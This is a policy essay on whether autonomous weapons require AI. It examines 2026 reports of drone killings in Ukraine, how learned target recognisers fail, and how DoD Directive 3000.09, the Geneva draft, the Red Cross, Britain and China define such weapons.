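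How large a part is less clear. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that operators had sent the drone to a specific gas station and that it was trained to recognise propane tanks. If the gas station was the target, a person had chosen it and the drone was only choosing which part to hit. That would make the drone semi-autonomous, although *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) calls it fully autonomous. If the operators were using the gas station only as a place to start looking for propane tanks, the drone was autonomous, but over a very small area. The published accounts fit the first reading at least as well as the second. The drone also seems to have killed these people because it failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded there, not because it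 mistook them for something else.

Both sides are still developing the technology. According to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine has been testing in Russian-occupied Crimea AI systems that select targets by themselves. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that the systems run on parts as cheap as a computer costing about $100. She does not say that the drones that hit Kyiv chose their own targets.

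### Were the 2024 deaths a first?

*New Scientist* published Kokhanovskyy's account on 10 June 2026 under the headline *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. One commentator's institute, the Oxford Internet Institute, used the same title for a notice (2026). Tom's Hardware called the deaths the "first autonomous killings of humans". Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, called them confirmed, which is too strong for one drone maker's account of a test that his government has not acknowledged.

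The claim about "autonomous killings" is wrong even if everything Kokhanovskyy said is true. Mines have killed people for generations without anyone choosing the victim. Scharre treats mines as a borderline case, but excluding them still leaves the Patriot battery that was in automatic mode when it killed Nathan White in 2003.

*New Scientist*'s claim is narrower because it is only about drones, and it may be right, though the Kargu-2 may have done the same thing in Libya years earlier. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) more cautiously wrote "probably for the first time" in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*.

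It does seem new for someone involved in supplying such weapons to say openly that they had been sent to find and kill people, with AI picking the targets. Patriot was meant to shoot down missiles, and a mine does not go looking for anyone. But the attack Kokhanovskyy described also resembles a minefield. If the drones are to kill everything they see in an area, the most important choice is where to send them. The AI has to find people and vehicles, but it doesn't have to tell a soldier from a farmer, because the people who launched the drones had in effect already decided that nobody in the area should be spared.

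### Does machine learning change the danger?

The evidence so far supports Scharre's argument that autonomy does not depend on intelligence. A critic could accept this and still think machine learning matters more, because it changes how a weapon goes wrong.

An engineer can check a fixed rule by reading it. If a weapon attacks any signal with a certain frequency and pulse pattern, the engineer can ask what else sends out such a signal and keep the weapon away from it. Engineers cannot check a learned recogniser this way, because training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the program gives the right answers on its example pictures, and those values do not add up to a rule that a person could read. They have to test it on other pictures instead. Good results show that it works on scenes like those in the test, but snow, smoke, new camouflage or a civilian truck with an odd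 load may be unlike anything in the training or test pictures. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that people still have to modify and retrain drones' models for new or complex environments.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts the objection more strongly, arguing that machine-learning weapons adapt in real time and that nobody can fully predict what they will do. Real-time adaptation is a feature of the learning weapons that Roff wanted to ban in 2016. According to published accounts, the V2U and the Molniya use less adaptable recognisers that are trained before the flight. These are still hard to predict, because nobody knows in advance every scene they will encounter.

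A weapon can be unsafe even when people can read its rules. TASM could confuse merchant ships with warships, and Patriot classified a British jet as a missile. But McGrath and other officers knew about TASM's weakness and were reluctant to fire it, and tests had already revealed Patriot's fault. With a learned recogniser, the people in charge may not discover the weakness until the weapon has hit the wrong target.

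Learning can also make a weapon more discriminating. In the 1990s the United States worked on LOCAAS, a loitering munition meant to find tanks, which are harder to detect than radars because they don't broadcast. LOCAAS was cancelled before it entered service, but a trained recogniser could now do part of its job. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers as very achievable, because they look so different from anything else a drone is likely to see. But it adds that both armies rely on civilian vehicles for much of their transport. A van carrying soldiers may look exactly like one carrying vegetables, and better training can't help if the images don't show the difference.

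How much harm a recogniser's mistakes cause depends heavily on how far the weapon can search. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a recogniser wrongly labels 1% of civilian vehicles as military. Over an area with 1,000 civilian vehicles, it will produce 10 false alarms on average. Over a stretch of road with 20, it will produce 0.2, or about one false alarm in every five searches. The recogniser is the same in both cases. The calculation is simply:

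expected false alarms = false-alarm rate × number of civilian vehicles the weapon examines

A drone that destroys itself in its first attack can hit only one wrong vehicle, so ten false alarms could lead to ten strikes only if there were at least ten drones. But even one drone is very likely to mistake a civilian vehicle for a target if it keeps searching. If it misidentifies 1% of civilian vehicles and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18% with 20 vehicles and over 99.99% with 1,000.

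A military can change a weapon's error rate and its freedom to search independently. If engineers cut the invented recogniser's error rate to a tenth, and commanders then trusted it to examine ten times as many vehicles, the expected number of false alarms would still be 10. The same calculation applies to fixed rules. McGrath made much the same point when he said that a wider search made TASM more likely to hit a merchant ship.

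The calculation favours learned recognisers by assuming that their error rate stays at 1% however far the drone flies. A longer search is likely to take the drone over more places that the training pictures did not cover, and the rate may rise there. The errors may not be independent either. If all the drones in a swarm carry the same recogniser, they may all misidentify the same truck.

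## How laws and policies define an autonomous weapon

Most official definitions of an autonomous weapon don't mention AI and depend instead on whether a person chooses the target. A few require the weapon to learn or to understand its orders. The definition a rule uses determines which weapons it covers.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The definition that the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time already used the phrase "select and engage" and referred to a "human operator". The current version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

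The glossary also settles the argument between Scharre and Roff over weapons like the Harpy, at least under American policy. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank, doesn't count as one. Programming in a radar signature therefore doesn't count as selecting a target. Just Security is slightly more cautious and calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the directive.

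The directive's definition leaves some cases unclear. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to take cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected.

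Under the directive, three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The Phalanx falls under this second exemption. The directive does not apply to mines.

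None of these rules depends on whether a system uses AI. The 2023 revision added separate duties for systems that do. Their AI has to be consistent with the department's five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Testers have to check that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. According to the Congressional Research Service, a system also has to be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

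The AI duties also cover semi-autonomous weapons, so the directive contains two independent tests, one for autonomy and one for AI. A drone with machine vision whose operator picks the target would not need the senior review but would have to meet the AI duties. An American version of the Harpy would need the review but might have no AI duties. This is uncertain because the directive's glossary does not define AI, and the Harpy's hand-written rules could count as AI in the broad sense of the word.

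It is unclear how much difference the revision made. Experts told Breaking Defense that it clarified the approval process without imposing major new limits, and one, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, thought it was meant to give project managers "a green light". The AI duties also matter only if people follow them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that some of the Pentagon's AI weapons projects do not closely follow its AI guidelines.

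### The rewrite that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The stated reason for the annual review was the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". This makes sense for the duties added in 2023, but it is a slightly odd reason to revise a policy whose main definition does not involve AI. The memorandum uses a federal statute's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set and, read broadly, includes the Phalanx.

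A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, worried that a hurried revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Senators Coons and Reed introduced a bill that treats autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence as separate subjects. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would set requirements for reviewing "autonomous weapon systems and artificial intelligence capabilities".

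No updated directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. An unpublished one could exist, because the law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defense committees about any change within 30 days, and it could do that without making the change public.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it partly operational by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes a description of its mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". This extends the word "autonomous" to drones in general, presumably including those that a pilot steers throughout.

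### The Geneva text and the Red Cross

In Geneva, a group of governmental experts has been working on a draft under the CCW. Its mandate ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The May 2025 version of the draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a person intervening. The description does not mention AI. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a text, which gives drafters a reason to keep the description vague.

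The group's mandate is ambiguous because it concerns "emerging technologies" in the area of lethal autonomous weapons. A state could argue that a gun from 1980 is not an emerging technology and so falls outside the discussion, even though it fits the description. The word "lethal" is also ambiguous, because some weapons are built to destroy missiles or radars and kill people only incidentally.

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons more broadly, as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Its 2021 position explains that a person activates such a weapon, but the weapon's sensors then trigger the strike when something matches a general "target profile". The user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This description fits a Harpy well, and also a mine, which the Red Cross has called a rudimentary autonomous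 weapon. Machine learning can make a weapon's effects harder to predict, so it affects which weapons the Red Cross wants states to ban, but not which ones it calls autonomous.

### Britain and China set a higher bar

A 2011 British Ministry of Defence doctrine note on unmanned aircraft reserved "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system would use that understanding to decide its own course of action. No weapon could do this in 2011, so Britain could oppose autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it had. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments.

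Britain has since moved to standards for human involvement. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites a 2024 Ministry of Defence publication that requires "appropriate human oversight", and a wider policy that refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". These phrases give commanders rough guidance but do not define an autonomous weapon. In 2023 another Lords committee was still urging the government to adopt a definition.

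China's 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks listed five basic characteristics:

1. The weapon is lethal.
2. No person intervenes or has control during the whole task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Very few weapons could meet all five conditions, and a military would probably have little reason to want one that did. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on weapons that meet all five would add little. In 2022 China proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which meet all five conditions, from "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control and which people can suspend at any time. The second category covers some autonomous weapons that do not meet all five conditions, but a drone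 that nobody can recall and that does not learn seems to fit neither category.

In a 2022 paper, *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared official definitions from states and from organisations such as NATO and the Red Cross. They found that the definitions focus on different aspects of the weapons, which makes it harder to agree on rules. They considered four aspects essential: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use.

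Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition requires a weapon to change its internal state in pursuit of a goal, without another agent's direct intervention. The weapon *may* also be able to change the rules by which it does so, which is roughly what learning means here, but the definition does not require this. It also allows an autonomous weapon to operate with a person in, on or out of the loop, which makes their category wider than the directive's.

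### Five weapons under five definitions

The table applies five definitions to five weapons. The verdicts are readings of the definitions, not official rulings. Both drones in the table use image recognition that engineers trained before the flight and that does not learn during it. The Roff column uses Roff's 2016 definition, which counted a weapon as autonomous only if it learns and changes its sub-goals in use. Roff later dropped this definition.

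| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Geneva draft (May 2025) | Red Cross (2021) | China (2018) | Roff (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mine** | Not covered: the directive excludes mines | Unclear: a tripped sensor may not count as identifying or selecting | Yes, in rudimentary form: the victim sets it off | No: it does not learn | No: people set the trigger in advance |
| **Phalanx in automatic mode** | Yes, but exempt from senior review when defending a crewed ship against missiles | Yes by function; unclear whether an anti-missile gun is "lethal" | Yes: sensor readings trigger the attack | No: the crew can stop it, and it does not learn | No: it follows preset rules |
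| **Harpy** | Yes, arguably: the user picks a class of radar, not a specific group | Yes by function; unclear whether an anti-radar weapon is "lethal" | Yes: the user does not know which radar it will hit | No: it does not learn | No: people programmed in the radar signature |
| **Learning drone, no operator** | Yes, and the AI duties apply | Yes: it finds and attacks a target without a person | Yes: it strikes whatever fits its target profile | No: its learning stopped before launch | No, unless it goes on learning and changes its sub-goals |
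| **Learning drone, operator picks the target** | No: it is semi-autonomous, but the AI duties apply | Probably no; unclear if the drone has to identify the target again after losing its link | No: a person chose the target | No: a person takes part in the task | No: a person chose the target |

In the first three columns, replacing the Harpy's fixed rules with machine learning does not change whether the weapon is autonomous, but having an operator choose the target does. Under China's definition and Roff's, none of the five weapons is autonomous, so a ban that used either definition would cover none of them. Roff, however, wanted separate rules for the sophisticated automatic weapons that the ban would miss.

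### Does the public debate confuse autonomy with AI?

The best-known example is an open letter that AI and robotics researchers released through the Future of Life Institute in July 2015. It defines autonomous weapons in the usual way, as weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention", and excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. But it also describes AI as having made such weapons feasible within "years, not decades", and warns of a "military AI arms race". The Harpy, which fits the letter's definition, had by then been in service for over twenty years.

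This criticism is fair about the letter's framing but less so about its substance. The letter's definition was wide enough to include old weapons, but its signatories had a particular new one in mind. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria, and finding a particular kind of person from a small drone takes better recognition software than finding a radar. The letter also proposed to ban only offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, which would not cover ship defences.

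In early 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

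The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". His objection is to one kind of software, so it is compatible with autonomous weapons that run on something else. Anthropic's refusal could not have kept the United States from having autonomous weapons, because the Phalanx had been one for over four decades. According to the same analysis, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

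In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon was less careful, claiming that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, since the directive allows supervised autonomous weapons and sets out how officials can approve unsupervised ones. In the next sentence, the Pentagon discussed responsibility for "any AI tool", as if autonomous capabilities and AI tools were the same subject.

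Confusion about the policy has practical consequences too. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an Army colonel who was developing defences against drones. He thought the directive forbade autonomy in uses that it actually allowed and exempted from senior review. CSIS also complained that the Pentagon had not defined an "AI-enabled" system.

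These are only examples, and they don't show how common the confusion is. No one seems to have surveyed people on whether an autonomous weapon needs AI, or counted how often journalists or officials treat the two as the same. Opinion surveys have mostly measured other things, such as how support for autonomous weapons changes with the circumstances of their use, the subject of a survey experiment Horowitz published in 2016. The charge that the public debate conflates autonomy with AI is plausible, but in two of the best-known examples the people accused of it defined their terms reasonably well.

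### Should a definition mention AI?

A definition based on AI would exclude crude autonomous weapons that work without it. For example, a cheap drone with a heat sensor could follow one fixed rule, to dive on anything warmer than its surroundings. It would kill soldiers, farmers and cattle alike. A treaty that banned only weapons built with machine learning would permit this drone but ban one that had learned to tell a tank from a tractor. Drafters would also have to decide what they meant by "AI".

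The case for including AI in the definition is mainly political. A definition based only on what a weapon does covers the Phalanx, as well as Aegis and Patriot in their automatic modes. Dozens of states rely on defences like these and would not sign a treaty that banned them. Some people therefore want a narrower definition that covers only new kinds of weapon.

A policy can define autonomous weapons broadly and then apply different rules to different kinds. The Pentagon does this by exempting certain supervised defences from the senior review. The Red Cross also uses a broad definition, but wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict where, for how long and against what they use the rest. Under this approach, the Phalanx can be an autonomous weapon and still be legal. This seems better than narrowing the definition, although states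 may find it just as hard to agree on the exemptions.

A better argument for mentioning AI somewhere in the rules starts from the claim in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Suppose such a program recommends hundreds of targets a day and an officer approves each after a few seconds. Under a definition that covers only the missile, every missile would be semi-autonomous because a person selected its target, even though the software did most of the selecting. The same would be true if the program used hand-written rules, but machine learning makes it much easier to build one that can handle many kinds of data.

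Another worry is that calling old weapons autonomous makes new ones look ordinary. If militaries have used autonomous weapons since the 1980s, a government can present a drone that hunts people as a small extension of existing practice. Bode and Watts argue that the way militaries use air defences has already weakened human control over them, which gives this worry some support.

The history is still accurate, and it includes the Patriot shootdowns, which suggest that autonomous weapons can be dangerous. A rule that suits the Phalanx also may not suit every other weapon that fits the same definition. A gun that shoots at fast missiles near its own ship, with a crew watching, poses much less risk to bystanders than a drone searching a town for people.
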